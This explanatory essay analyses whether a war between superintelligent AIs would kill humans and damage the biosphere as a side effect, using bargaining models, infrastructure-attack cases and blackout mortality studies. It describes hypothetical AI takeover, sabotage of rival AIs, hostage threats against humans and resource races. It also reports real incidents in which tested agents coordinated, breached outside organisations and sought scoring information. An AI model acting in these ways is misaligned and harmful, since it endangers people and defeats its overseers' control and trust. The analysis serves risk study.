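# Would a war between superintelligent AIs destroy humanity and the biosphere as a side effect?

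## What is meant by conflict between superintelligences, and why would humans be bystanders?

A war between superintelligent AIs is a hypothetical event in which two or more AIs, each far more capable than any human, use force against one another. Most writing on the dangers of advanced AI concerns a single AI that turns on its makers, but in a war between AIs, people could die in huge numbers even if neither side was trying to kill them, much as people in a neutral country could starve after a nuclear exchange between two other powers.

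### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including strategy and engineering. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish it from artificial general intelligence, which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are ahead of frogs or fieldmice.

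An AI takeover is the seizure of effectively all power from humans by one or more AIs. If one AI or unified body ends up with all the decisive power, the result is a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought into the field. If several AIs hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest, the result is a multipolar outcome. The difference depends on whether one AI has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to defeat all rivals together. An AI with this advantage may become a singleton with little fighting. A serious war requires rivals that lack it, or that at least cannot tell that the other side has it. Such a war could break out during a takeover, while human governments still command armies, or long afterwards, when humans have no say in anything.

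A conflict between superintelligences could take forms other than physical combat. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) lists cyber war, an economic war of attrition and "hot" war with physical weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger expected one form to turn into another whenever the change favoured one side. They thought hot war the most dangerous for humans, because its indirect effects could cover the Earth's whole surface.

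### How two could exist at once

Rival superintelligences could emerge from a close race. Turchin and Denkenberger guessed that about a hundred teams were working towards general AI, all within two years of each other and evenly spread, which would put roughly seven days between one success and the next. Their companion chapter, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, supposes a thousand teams within one year and arrives at about eight hours. Each figure is just a guessed span of time divided by a guessed number of teams, and a few front-runners could easily be well ahead of the rest. Their argument about behaviour is more persuasive. A team that learns of a rival's launch has a reason to start its own system at once, ready or not, which closes the gap. Less obviously, the owners of a runaway AI would probably still have its code and might start a second copy to hunt down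 the first.

Whether a one-week lead matters depends on how fast the leading AI can turn it into power. Bostrom expects the lead to grow, because further improvement gets easier as an AI improves itself. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that progress in intelligence may follow a logarithmic law, in which case equal effort produces smaller and smaller gains and the follower catches up. Turchin and Denkenberger add that a self-improving AI has to test each new version of itself, so a week may be too short to win a decisive advantage.

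Nobody has settled whether one superintelligent AI would quickly overtake all the others. Someone who is sure that it would has little reason to worry about wars between AIs.

### Why rivals would usually prefer a deal

Two comparable AIs that want the same things would not necessarily fight, because war destroys resources they could have shared. The political scientist James Fearon considered this waste the central puzzle about war, and his *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) models it in a few lines of algebra.

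Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1. If they fight, A takes all of it with probability p, and B takes all of it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, in the same units as the prize. On average, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. If they instead divide the prize peacefully, A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. A does better than in war if x is greater than p − a. B does better if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which means x is less than p + b. Any x between p − a and p + b is therefore better than war for both sides. This interval, called the bargaining range, has width a + b, so it exists whenever fighting reduces either side's payoff.

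For example, if each side has an even chance of winning (p = 0.5) and would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting (a = b = 0.1), the expected value of war is 0.4 for each. Any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both better off than fighting, and an even split is the obvious choice.

As Fearon stresses, the costs in the model are relative to the value of the prize. If two AIs were fighting over the Earth and whatever lies beyond it, the loss of many data centres might matter very little to them. If a and b were each 0.001, for illustration, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war would run from 0.499 to 0.501. A deal would still be possible, but a tiny disagreement about the odds of winning would be enough to prevent it.

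The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be split. Bargaining can still fail in three ways. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and can gain by exaggerating it. If A and B both put their own chance of winning at 0.8, and each expects losses from fighting worth 0.1 of the prize, each will insist on at least 0.7 of it, and their demands will add up to more than the whole. The second is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side could later gain by breaking it, typically because its power is growing. The third is a prize that cannot be divided, such as a throne. Fearon found this the least convincing of the three, since side payments can usually make up the difference.

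Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applied the model to a conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. He argued that failures of information and commitment are especially likely in such a conflict because AI capabilities are hard to measure and can jump suddenly. Sudden jumps would also be a problem between two AIs, but measurement may be less of one, since two superintelligences might be much better at assessing each other's capabilities than humans are at assessing either's.

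Goldstein leaves out AIs that are vastly stronger than humans, and his reason explains why people would be bystanders in a war between such AIs. He notes that strategic models of conflict don't apply to humans stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger party loses almost nothing in the encounter. Two such AIs would bargain with each other because each could hurt the other. If humans could seriously harm neither, neither would need their consent, so humans would have no part in the bargaining even though they live where the war is fought.

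### Whose losses count

Human deaths are an externality in such a war, a harm that falls on those outside the decision and so does not restrain the ones making it. In the model, these deaths count toward a and b only if a combatant values or needs humans.

A small extension of Fearon's model, again with invented numbers, illustrates this. Suppose A's cost of war is a = d + wh, where d is the damage to A's own assets, h is the harm to humans on a scale from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (everybody dead), and w is the share of the prize that A would give up to prevent everybody's death. If the odds are even, d is 0.1 for both sides, and w is zero for both, the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6 whether the war would kill no one or everyone.

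Now suppose that only A cares about humans, with w = 0.2, and that the war would kill everyone. A's cost rises to 0.3, and the range widens to between 0.2 and 0.6. This leaves more room for peace, but all of the added settlements favor B, which can now hold out for as much as 0.8 of the prize. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a cruder version of this, in which an indifferent AI threatens to release a virus that would kill all humans unless its human-friendly opponent gives way. The threat would be pointless if the opponent didn't care about people. So it helps if one combatant cares about humans, but it also lets the other use them as hostages.

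Human wars have a milder form of the same problem. Leaders may enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon leaves this out of his model but says he believes it is very important in practice. Yet human leaders always bear some of the harm, because they need recruits, taxpayers and harvests, and breathe the same air as everyone else. An AI whose mines, factories and power plants ran without people would have none of these ties. Until then it would depend on human workers for chips and electricity, so their deaths would count in a, as the loss of equipment does. The same reasoning applies to the biosphere, meaning all life on Earth and the air, water and soil that sustain it. A combatant would have reason to spare crops or the ozone layer only so far as it had some use or liking for them.

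The externality affects how the combatants fight as well as whether they do. Suppose an AI could disable its rival in either of two ways, one of which takes slightly fewer resources but kills millions of bystanders. An AI wholly indifferent to people would choose that one. Because the difference in resources is small, even very slight concern for people could reverse the choice. Whether combatants would have such a reason to hold back depends on their values and needs, which the bargaining model does not cover.

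### What counts as collateral harm

Collateral harm is death or damage that a combatant causes without aiming at it. In their chapter on military AI, Turchin and Denkenberger describe two ways it could reach people. An attack on an AI's hardware could kill people who live nearby, or the effects may spread far beyond the battlefield, like smoke from a nuclear war or a cyberweapon that ran out of control. They expect the damage to be worse because AIs at war would probably be hidden and spread over many sites, which would make precise attacks difficult.

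A war between AIs could also include deliberate killing, which is easy to confuse with collateral harm. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the AI would have done the same thing if no humans had been there. An AI that cuts a region's electricity because its rival's data centres run on it would have done so in an empty region too, so the people who then go without clean water are collateral victims, even if the AI foresaw their deaths. The killing is deliberate if an AI kills people to stop them from building more rivals, which Turchin and Denkenberger consider a possible tactic for a young AI short of time. People would also be deliberate targets in what nuclear strategists call a counter-value attack, a strike at whatever the enemy values, if the enemy values people.

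An AI could also kill everyone without having a rival. Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a single AI with no interest in humans would use the biosphere for energy or leave the Earth to freeze by enclosing the Sun. He adds that it would also have a motive to act against humanity, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another. A war between AIs would therefore change the outcome for humanity only if at least some of them would have let people live in peacetime.

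Wars that humans fight with the help of AI are a separate case. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the United States and China could speed up the automation of nuclear decisions and make each side fear that the balance of power was shifting. They treat the loss of human control over AI as a further danger beyond war between states. In a war between states, people give the orders and pick the targets, and at least some of the dead are citizens to whom a government answers. The distinction would be less clear if AIs merged with existing states and inherited their borders and some of their values, as Turchin and Denkenberger imagine for a slow transition. Such an AI-state might well count its own population as an asset while targeting the enemy's.

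### A short history, and what can serve as evidence

The idea predates the field. In *The Investigation* (1959), by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, a character predicts that the Soviet–American arms race will end with two ever-growing electronic brains, one on each side of the ocean, playing chess with humans as pawns. Turchin and Denkenberger, who translated the passage, report that the character thinks this game would be more destructive than nuclear war.

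For decades, AI risk researchers did little work on war between superintelligent AIs. Turchin and Denkenberger called the subject under-explored and gave two reasons. Most people in AI safety expected one AI to improve itself so fast that it would have no rivals, and others expected several AIs to negotiate so well that they would merge. Rendall and colleagues write that international relations scholars have also concentrated overwhelmingly on "narrow" AI, which works only within specific domains. Turchin and Denkenberger gave the subject only a few paragraphs. They called it "clear" that a war between AIs on Earth could cause human extinction, and supported this mainly by analogy with nuclear winter and fallout.

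The best-known exchange took place in 2023 in the comments under Soares's post. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover was conflict between powerful AIs, which might grab resources or develop recklessly fast to win. Soares answered that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources. Both said they had not thought much about the question.

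Nobody has ever observed a conflict between superintelligences, so we cannot estimate from past cases how often one would kill bystanders. The evidence is indirect and varies widely in strength. Bargaining theory can show which conditions make war more or less likely, but its historical examples are wars between human states, whose leaders could not copy themselves or rewrite their own minds. Arguments about what an AI would want are weaker still, because that depends on how people build it. The evidence about physical effects is stronger, because how long a city survives without electricity, how much soot it takes to ruin a harvest and how much waste heat the planet can shed do not depend on who is fighting or why. We can therefore use studies of blackouts, nuclear winter, pandemics and the Earth's energy balance to test claims about what a given attack would do to people and other life,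 but not to predict whether any AI would launch it.

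## How would they fight, and what happens to people when infrastructure is the target?

A war between AIs would harm people through whatever the AIs tried to break. The Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz distinguished wars that aim to change an enemy's mind from wars that aim to leave the enemy helpless. In their chapter on military AI, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that the two kinds converge, because threatening someone's existence is the most powerful way to change their mind. An AI is helpless without computers or the electricity to run them. People need electricity too, so much of the danger to bystanders would exist even if nobody used a nuclear or biological weapon.

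### The forms it could take

Turchin and Denkenberger mention cyber war, an economic war of attrition and hot war, but do not work out what each would involve. Elsewhere they also describe sabotaging a rival still in development and fighting through human states. A real war would probably mix several of these.

Sabotage would probably come early, since a rival AI is easiest to beat before it is finished. The targets would be its training data, its code and the people who write that code. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI that erases a competing team's hard drives, puts errors into its programs and phones its researchers late at night to intimidate them. This takes little more than a network connection, and few people outside the laboratory would notice. Bystanders are in more danger if the rival is already in use. Turchin and Denkenberger mention that a cyberattack might rewrite the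 goals of the other side's AI. If that AI was running a port or an electricity grid, the new goals would affect everyone who relied on the port or grid.

In a cyber war, the attacker targets the rival's own computers and those that control its power, cooling and factories. The attacker needs access, and enough computing power to find weaknesses faster than the defender can repair them. Bystanders use much of the same software as the combatants, so malicious code can spread to them. Computers also control more and more of the machines around them. In their classification of AI catastrophes, Turchin and Denkenberger give the examples of hijacked aircraft and factories that start to produce toxic chemicals.

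In an economic war of attrition, each AI would presumably try to starve the other of chips, fuel, metals and electricity by outbidding it, buying up its suppliers or persuading governments to impose embargoes. Nobody would be hurt at first, but people buy fuel and electricity in the same markets. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that around three million people died in Bengal in 1943 without any great fall in the supply of rice, because wartime spending had pushed its price far beyond a rural labourer's wages. Some historians think the shortage was worse than Sen allowed, but few doubt that high prices caused many of the deaths. Two very rich AIs could unintentionally push the price of electricity or fertiliser beyond what people can afford in a similar way.

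In a hot war, AIs would use missiles, drones and bombs against data centres, power stations, chip factories and the cables between them. An AI would have to build these weapons, steal them or get them from a government. The attacks would kill bystanders both directly and by cutting off what they need to live. Turchin and Denkenberger expect more of this kind of war if AIs gain power slowly. An AI with a huge technological lead could disarm its enemies with small, subtle tools, whereas near-equals would have to invest in destructive hardware, as states do. So the close race that makes a war between AIs possible would also make it more violent.

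They also expect many bystander deaths because of what has happened in human wars. They cite estimates that wars have killed about one civilian for every combatant through history, and that the ratio reached four to one in the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. Weapons had become more accurate, but fighters were hiding in towns. The ratio is a poor guide to a war between machines, but hiding among people would still help an AI. Its hardware would be harder to find and, if its enemy cared about people at all, harder to attack.

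The AIs could also fight through human states. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI that works with its owners has an early advantage because it does not have to hide from them, and they expect the most ambitious owners to be military. Generals and their AI advisers would then choose the targets, and the weapons would come from existing arsenals. Turchin and Denkenberger also suggest that a state that was falling behind might strike first, attacking the leader's AI facilities, chip factories and scientists, perhaps with nuclear weapons, because it expects to lose everything if it waits. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, because the leader cannot credibly promise to treat the other side leniently once it has won.

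They also argue that if one military AI aims to kill everyone outside a group, and its enemy aims to kill everyone inside it, the two together are equivalent to a single AI that aims to kill everyone. This holds only if both target whole populations and their targets together include everyone. Few armies have had such aims, and most wars have neutrals. These deaths would also be deliberate rather than a side effect of the war.

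### How quickly it could start, and between whom

Turchin and Denkenberger compare the outbreak of an AI war to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped make American share prices plunge and recover in about half an hour. They suggest that a stable stand-off between two AIs could break down within minutes or even milliseconds, and that the AIs could start attacking each other with increasingly powerful cyberweapons.

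Only the software part of the war could go that fast, since an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive and a city takes days to run out of water. But no human could step in before the first attacks landed. The comparison also slightly understates the danger, because the stock exchanges cancelled thousands of the worst trades afterwards, and the damage from a fire in a power station can't be reversed that way.

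Good intentions would not rule out a war either. Turchin and Denkenberger consider two AIs that both want to help people but disagree about how, or suspect each other of lying. They could show each other their source code to prove good faith, but a clever enough AI could fake it. If neither can prove its good faith, both have a reason to arm. The result might be a long truce. Each might also build a doomsday device to deter the other, and if the two devices had incompatible triggers, catastrophe would be certain. Turchin and Denkenberger also imagine each AI threatening to torture humans to make the other switch itself off, though an AI that carried out such a threat could hardly count as benevolent. A more believable worry is that two well-meaning AIs would spare water and power systems only until one thought it was about to lose.

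### Why infrastructure is the natural target

An AI is a program, but it runs on machines in data centres, some of which use as much electricity as a city. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. That would supply nearly 800,000 average American homes, which use about 1.2 kilowatts each. As Mint's *Decoded* explains, a data centre also needs cooling and fast network links, which makes it difficult to move. Damage to the power or cooling equipment can stop the whole site even if every server survives.

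Armies have already started to attack data centres. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the sites supported enemy intelligence work, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. The drones damaged the buildings and cut the power, and fire-suppression systems soaked equipment. TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* reported that nearly 60 online services went down.

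Russia also struck Ukrainian data centres, and Ukraine then hit five Russian ones between 8 and 18 October, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). Three belonged to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, which had practised for losing one of its six sites, but not three in four days. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, reported that two of the three shut down completely. The other, in Kaluga, had a capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. That is about a fifteenth of Colossus 2's capacity. According to ABC News, data centres are even softer targets than oil refineries because a drone with a fairly small explosive charge can do lasting damage.

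The attacks were much better at interrupting services than at destroying data. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet activist group, told reporters that the strikes had set the country far behind in AI. But Yandex said that the supercomputers at two of the sites were unharmed and that it had moved them elsewhere, according to 24 Chasa's *"Яндекс" загуби безвъзвратно 3% от облачните си данни след атаките*, a Bulgarian news item that draws on Reuters. The company has an obvious interest in saying so. However, Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex also admitted to permanently losing 2.84% of its customers' data, and claimed that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. AWS similarly could not recover data that existed only at two of its damaged sites, but most of its customers restarted from copies in other regions.

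A superintelligence would surely keep backups, so an enemy could destroy the building it was running in and find it running elsewhere the next day. To eliminate it, the enemy would have to find every copy or cut off the electricity, cooling, chips and network links that every copy needs. If the copies are well hidden, cutting these off may be the only option, and it is far worse for bystanders. Yandex's response is a small example of how the defender would behave. The company opened a new site at an undisclosed location and is spreading its computing over more places.

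Lawyers restrain human armies a little when the target is infrastructure. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă* retells a Politico report on the Russian strikes, which compares hitting a data centre to hitting a power plant that soldiers and civilians share. The legal expert Kubo Macak explained in the report that a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military operations and its destruction brings a concrete military advantage. In a war between AIs, almost any data centre or power station that the enemy could use would pass both tests.

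The shared dependence might not last. An AI with its own gas turbines or reactors would not need the public grid, and its enemy would gain little by attacking the grid. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly note that setting off a global catastrophe to get rid of rivals makes sense for a young AI only if it has an independent energy source and a safe location. The public grid is therefore most at risk early on, while the AIs still depend on infrastructure that people built. It is also at risk if only one side has its own supply, since that side can black out a continent with little harm to itself.

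People also depend on data centres. *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield* (Jain, 2026) reports that after the Gulf strikes, millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi could not pay for taxis, order food or open their banking apps. In Russia, commercial courts had to postpone hearings. These are inconveniences, but the same kind of failure would be deadly in a world that had handed its power stations, warehouses and hospitals to AIs. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that if an all-powerful AI broke down, everything under its control would stop. The same would happen in a region whose AI had just lost a war.

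People might cut the power themselves. Turchin and Denkenberger expect humans hunting a runaway AI to consider shutting down the internet, turning off electricity around the world or launching nuclear strikes. Two AIs at war would look at least as alarming as one runaway AI, so some of the worst damage could come from frightened governments trying to stop the war.

### How an attack spreads beyond its target

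NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, is the case that best supports the fear of runaway cyberweapons. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) traces how it entered Ukraine in June 2017 through the updates of a local accounting program and reached offices around the world within hours. It crippled the drug maker Merck, the shipping company Maersk and many others, and it spread back into Russia. The White House put the damage at more than ten billion dollars. Maersk, which handled close to a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, had to rebuild almost its entire network. It could do so quickly only because a power cut had already taken one server in Ghana offline.

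A cyberweapon can also be precise if its makers take the trouble. Stuxnet, an earlier cyberweapon, physically wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. It also infected roughly 100,000 other computers, but did very little to them because its makers had written it to act on one particular set of machines. A superintelligence would presumably be better than any human team at making precise weapons, but whether it would bother depends on how much it cared about bystanders.

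Cyberattacks on power grids have so far done limited damage. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. A second attack a year later darkened part of Kyiv for about an hour. Russian missiles and drones have since done far more damage to the same grid because they destroyed equipment that the hackers had left mostly in working order. To cause a long blackout with software alone, an AI would need to wreck the machinery in places where nobody could switch to manual control. Such places are becoming more common. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that power, transport and food production could once carry on without computers but are losing that ability.

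AIs have already harmed outsiders without any war. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly after information about how the test would be scored. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests its staff had misconfigured, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

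The agents seem to have harmed Hugging Face, which was not their enemy, because it looked useful for another goal. In a war, a hospital network with spare computing power or a utility with a useful connection might suffer for the same reason. All of these AI systems were far short of superintelligence, and human carelessness caused some of what went wrong, so the incidents are weak evidence of how a much more capable AI would choose to fight. But they make it hard to assume that a conflict would stay inside the networks where it began.

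### A long blackout, step by step

Suppose a war cuts off electricity across a continent and keeps it off. Trains stop at once, and card payments fail. Mobile phone masts run on batteries for a few hours, and hospitals switch to diesel generators.

Water is the first serious problem. Electric pumps push it from the treatment works to the tap, and many towns keep only about a day's supply in raised tanks. The upper floors of tall buildings lose water first. Sewage pumps stop too, so waste runs into the rivers and lakes that people are starting to drink from. Waterworks with generators can keep running until they run out of diesel.

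Almost everything else depends on that diesel. Filling stations have plenty of fuel underground, but most need electricity to pump it out, and the refineries and pipelines that would resupply them need electricity too. Once the fuel already in vehicles and generator tanks runs out, hospitals lose power, the remaining waterworks stop and lorries no longer move. In winter, most heating has already failed by then, since even a gas boiler needs electricity for its pump and controls.

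Food would not run out immediately, but much of it would be far from the people who need it. The US Congress created the EMP Commission to study how the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion would affect the country. In its 2008 report on critical infrastructure, the commission estimated that supermarkets hold enough food to feed the local population for one to three days, and that regional warehouses hold about a month's supply. Without transport, people in cities would go hungry while grain sat in silos a few hundred kilometres away. Frozen and chilled food would spoil within days.

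Factories make most nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas and air at high pressure, and they need a steady supply of gas and electricity. Erisman and colleagues estimated in *How a Century of Ammonia Synthesis Changed the World* (2008) that this fertiliser helps to feed nearly half of humanity. If production stopped, farmers would still have some fertiliser in store, so the first harvest would suffer more from the lack of diesel and irrigation. The second would suffer from the lack of all three.

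Repairs depend on the same systems that have failed. Crews need fuel, telephones and food. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order in factories that need power, and this often takes more than a year. In a war, unlike after a storm, an enemy may also try to stop the repairs. Ukraine's engineers have had to work under repeated bombardment, and an AI that wanted to keep its rival without power would have a strong reason to hit the same substations again.

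### How many people would die?

Short blackouts kill few people, but more than official counts include. Anderson and Bell's *Lights Out* (2012) found that deaths in New York City rose 28% above normal during the August 2003 blackout, or about 90 additional deaths in a city of eight million.

Puerto Rico provides the best modern evidence on a long blackout. Hurricane Maria knocked out the island's whole grid in September 2017. Kishore and colleagues surveyed some 3,300 households for *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018) and found that the households had gone an average of 84 days without electricity and 68 without water by the end of 2017. They estimated 4,645 extra deaths, with a range of about 800 to 8,500, and linked around a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. A team at George Washington University used death records and estimated 2,975 extra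 deaths by February 2018. The island had about 3.3 million people, so either estimate means roughly one extra death per thousand. Some of those deaths were caused by the storm itself rather than the loss of power.

The best-known forecast for the United States, that up to 90% of Americans could die within a year of losing the grid, is nearly a thousand times worse. The EMP Commission's 2008 infrastructure report contains no calculation that produces this number, though people often credit the commission with it. The figure came up at a congressional hearing that year, when Representative Roscoe Bartlett described the plot of a forthcoming novel, William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which about nine-tenths of the population dies. William Graham, the commission's chairman, replied that this was in the right range because a basically rural economy could support roughly a tenth of the population,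 about 30 million people. Peter Pry, who had been on the commission's staff, repeated the claim for years afterwards.

Graham's argument rests on a shaky comparison with the past. The United States had 76 million inhabitants in 1900, when hardly any farm had electricity and nobody made fertiliser from air. By the same reasoning, about a quarter of the 2008 population could have survived, not a tenth. But the country in 1900 also had around 20 million horses and mules, and many people who knew how to farm with them. Americans today would have to relearn those skills while starving, so the 1900 figure doesn't guarantee that a quarter would survive.

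Others object that the grid would not stay down. The Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund, concluded in 2019 that a single high-altitude nuclear explosion could black out several states but would destroy few large transformers and would not bring down the national grid. Supporters of the commission accused the institute of assuming too weak a pulse. The dispute matters less for a war between AIs, because they could attack the grid repeatedly and in other ways.

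Puerto Rico's blackout doesn't show how many people would die in a much larger one, because the island had outside help. Ships brought food and diesel, aircraft flew patients to the mainland, and thousands of line workers arrived. If all of North America lost power, help on that scale would have to cross an ocean, and if the whole world did, there would be none. The death rate would then depend mostly on food and would be far above one in a thousand, but nobody has a tested method for estimating how far above. Deaths in a year-long continental blackout could range from a few per cent of the population to a large majority.

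*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model of crop yields to estimate what farms would produce after a global loss of electrical infrastructure. Yields of the four main crops would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year, while farmers rationed their stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticide, and by 35% to 48% once those stocks were gone. Parts of Europe and the Americas could lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose much less because their farmers already use less fuel, fertiliser and pesticide.

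So more than half of the harvest would remain. That is more food than it sounds, because *Redefining Agricultural Yields* (2013) found that only 55% of the calories in the world's crops go directly to people. Most of the rest feeds animals. If people ate the animal feed too and shared the food evenly, even the later harvests would provide nearly as many calories as people now get directly from crops. But they would not share it evenly, especially without lorries and ships. The deaths would be heaviest in big cities and in countries that import most of their food, and could easily run into the billions.

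### Could it kill everyone?

Even if the 90% figure applied to the whole world, about 800 million people would survive, roughly as many as were alive in the middle of the eighteenth century. According to the International Energy Agency, roughly 750 million people had no electricity in 2023. Many of them would still suffer badly if trade, medicine and imported fuel disappeared, but subsistence farmers in the highlands of Ethiopia or New Guinea would not starve because of a blackout in Shanghai. Extinction would require killing these people too, which cutting off electricity could not do because they already live without it.

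Turchin and Denkenberger compare civilisation to an animal, in which a very small injury can kill every cell. The comparison fits a large city quite well but humanity as a whole much less well, because a village, unlike a liver cell, can live alone. But they think a computer virus able to hit only one kind of target, such as infrastructure, would not cause an extinction-level catastrophe. To do that, it would have to affect nearly all computerised systems, including weapons, and be designed to do as much damage as possible.

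They also point out that sites such as dams, nuclear reactors and stores of spent nuclear fuel become dangerous when nobody looks after them, and they count about a thousand nuclear facilities in the world. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactors melted down after a tsunami cut off their power. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation, while the evacuation and its aftermath killed more than 2,000 people. Many such accidents at once, with no crews to contain them, would poison large areas for decades and add to the deaths from hunger and disease. Most of the inhabited world would still be fit to live in, particularly the regions with no reactors.

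An attack on infrastructure could therefore kill more people than any war in history, and perhaps most of humanity, but almost certainly not everyone. It might contribute more to extinction indirectly, by leaving survivors very poorly equipped to cope with a pandemic or a run of failed harvests if the same war caused either. After a long blackout, they would have no vaccine factories, few working hospitals and no food trade.

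## Would rivals strip the Earth of resources to win?

Two AIs at war could also kill people by building things. To produce more weapons, chips and power than its enemy, each side would need land, metal and energy, and people are already using much of what is easiest to reach. If both sides expanded their industry as fast as they could, their mines, factories and power plants could make the Earth unlivable even if no weapon hit a city.

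### Christiano's argument

Christiano made the case for this in his comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that develops its industry as fast as possible will wreck the human habitat and kill a lot of people as a by-product.
2. Keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI down only a little. He guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.
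3. For AIs as a whole, that delay costs almost nothing, because nearly all the resources they could ever use are far from Earth and will still be there a month later. He guesses that an AI could gain somewhere between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans.
4. For one AI that faces a peer, going a couple of days faster can mean a much larger share of the total.
5. So AIs that would spare people in peacetime might not do so in a war.

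Christiano doubts that a lone AI would kill everyone for resources because the gain in the third step is so small. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he points out that people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI with an equally weak preference for human survival would leave people alive. Conflict between AIs worried him more because war takes away this protection.

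He gave no figures for the fourth step, and the argument depends on them.

### What sparing people costs, with and without a rival

The cost of sparing is the time or resources an AI gives up by keeping humans or the Earth's environment intact. The collective cost is the loss to all AIs together, and the competitive cost is one AI's loss relative to its rival.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much AIs would collectively lose by keeping humans alive. He thinks it would probably delay their industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. The philosopher Toby Ord's work supports this. He estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the expansion of the universe puts only about one part in five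 billion of the galaxies we could reach beyond our reach each year. At that rate, a month's delay would put about one part in sixty billion out of reach.

The share of resources an AI would have to give up also depends on what it spares. Greenblatt expects that preserving the Earth's environment would take the most, though still less than a billionth. Keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less, and keeping them only as computer copies of their brains might take around a trillionth. An AI that cared very slightly about humans could therefore save them and nothing else on Earth.

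A reader objected under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a billionth of the universe is still an enormous amount, and that an AI might prefer a galaxy to saving the Earth. The reader compared this to someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and so buys only peaches. Greenblatt answered that he had a different kind of caring in mind, the willingness to spend a small fraction of one's wealth on something however rich one is. He agreed that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not spare anyone. So even what rivals would collectively give up to spare the Earth is a small loss only to an AI that cares in the way Greenblatt described.

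Greenblatt also lists exceptions, including Christiano's case. A slight concern for humans would not be enough to save them if several AIs were in a huge industrial race, could not coordinate, and would each lose a substantial share of their resources by sparing people. Greenblatt does not work out when the share would be substantial.

### The race in numbers

Suppose two AIs are the same size, and each doubles its industry every T days. One of them stops growing for d days to protect people and then carries on as before. During the pause its rival grows by a factor of 2^(d/T). After that both grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays the same, and the AI that paused has this share of the total:

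share = 1/(1 + 2^(d/T))

The share is about 48% if the pause lasts a tenth of a doubling time, 33% if it lasts one doubling time, and 0.1% if it lasts ten. A month's pause therefore matters little if industry doubles every ten years, but is ruinous if it doubles every three days.

Now suppose that a pause lasts one doubling time and that if either AI refuses to pause, its industry will kill everyone. Let w again be the share of the prize that an AI would give up to prevent that. If the rival pauses, an AI that carries on raises its share from a half to two-thirds, so it will pause only if w is more than a sixth. If the rival carries on, everyone will die anyway, and pausing would only cut the AI's share from a half to a third. So when w is less than a sixth, each AI does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. Everyone dies, and each AI gets half the prize, the same share it would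 have had if both had paused.

If the pause lasted only a tenth of a doubling time, w would have to be about 0.017. That is far easier to meet, but it is still 17 million times higher than the value of one billionth that might be enough for a lone AI.

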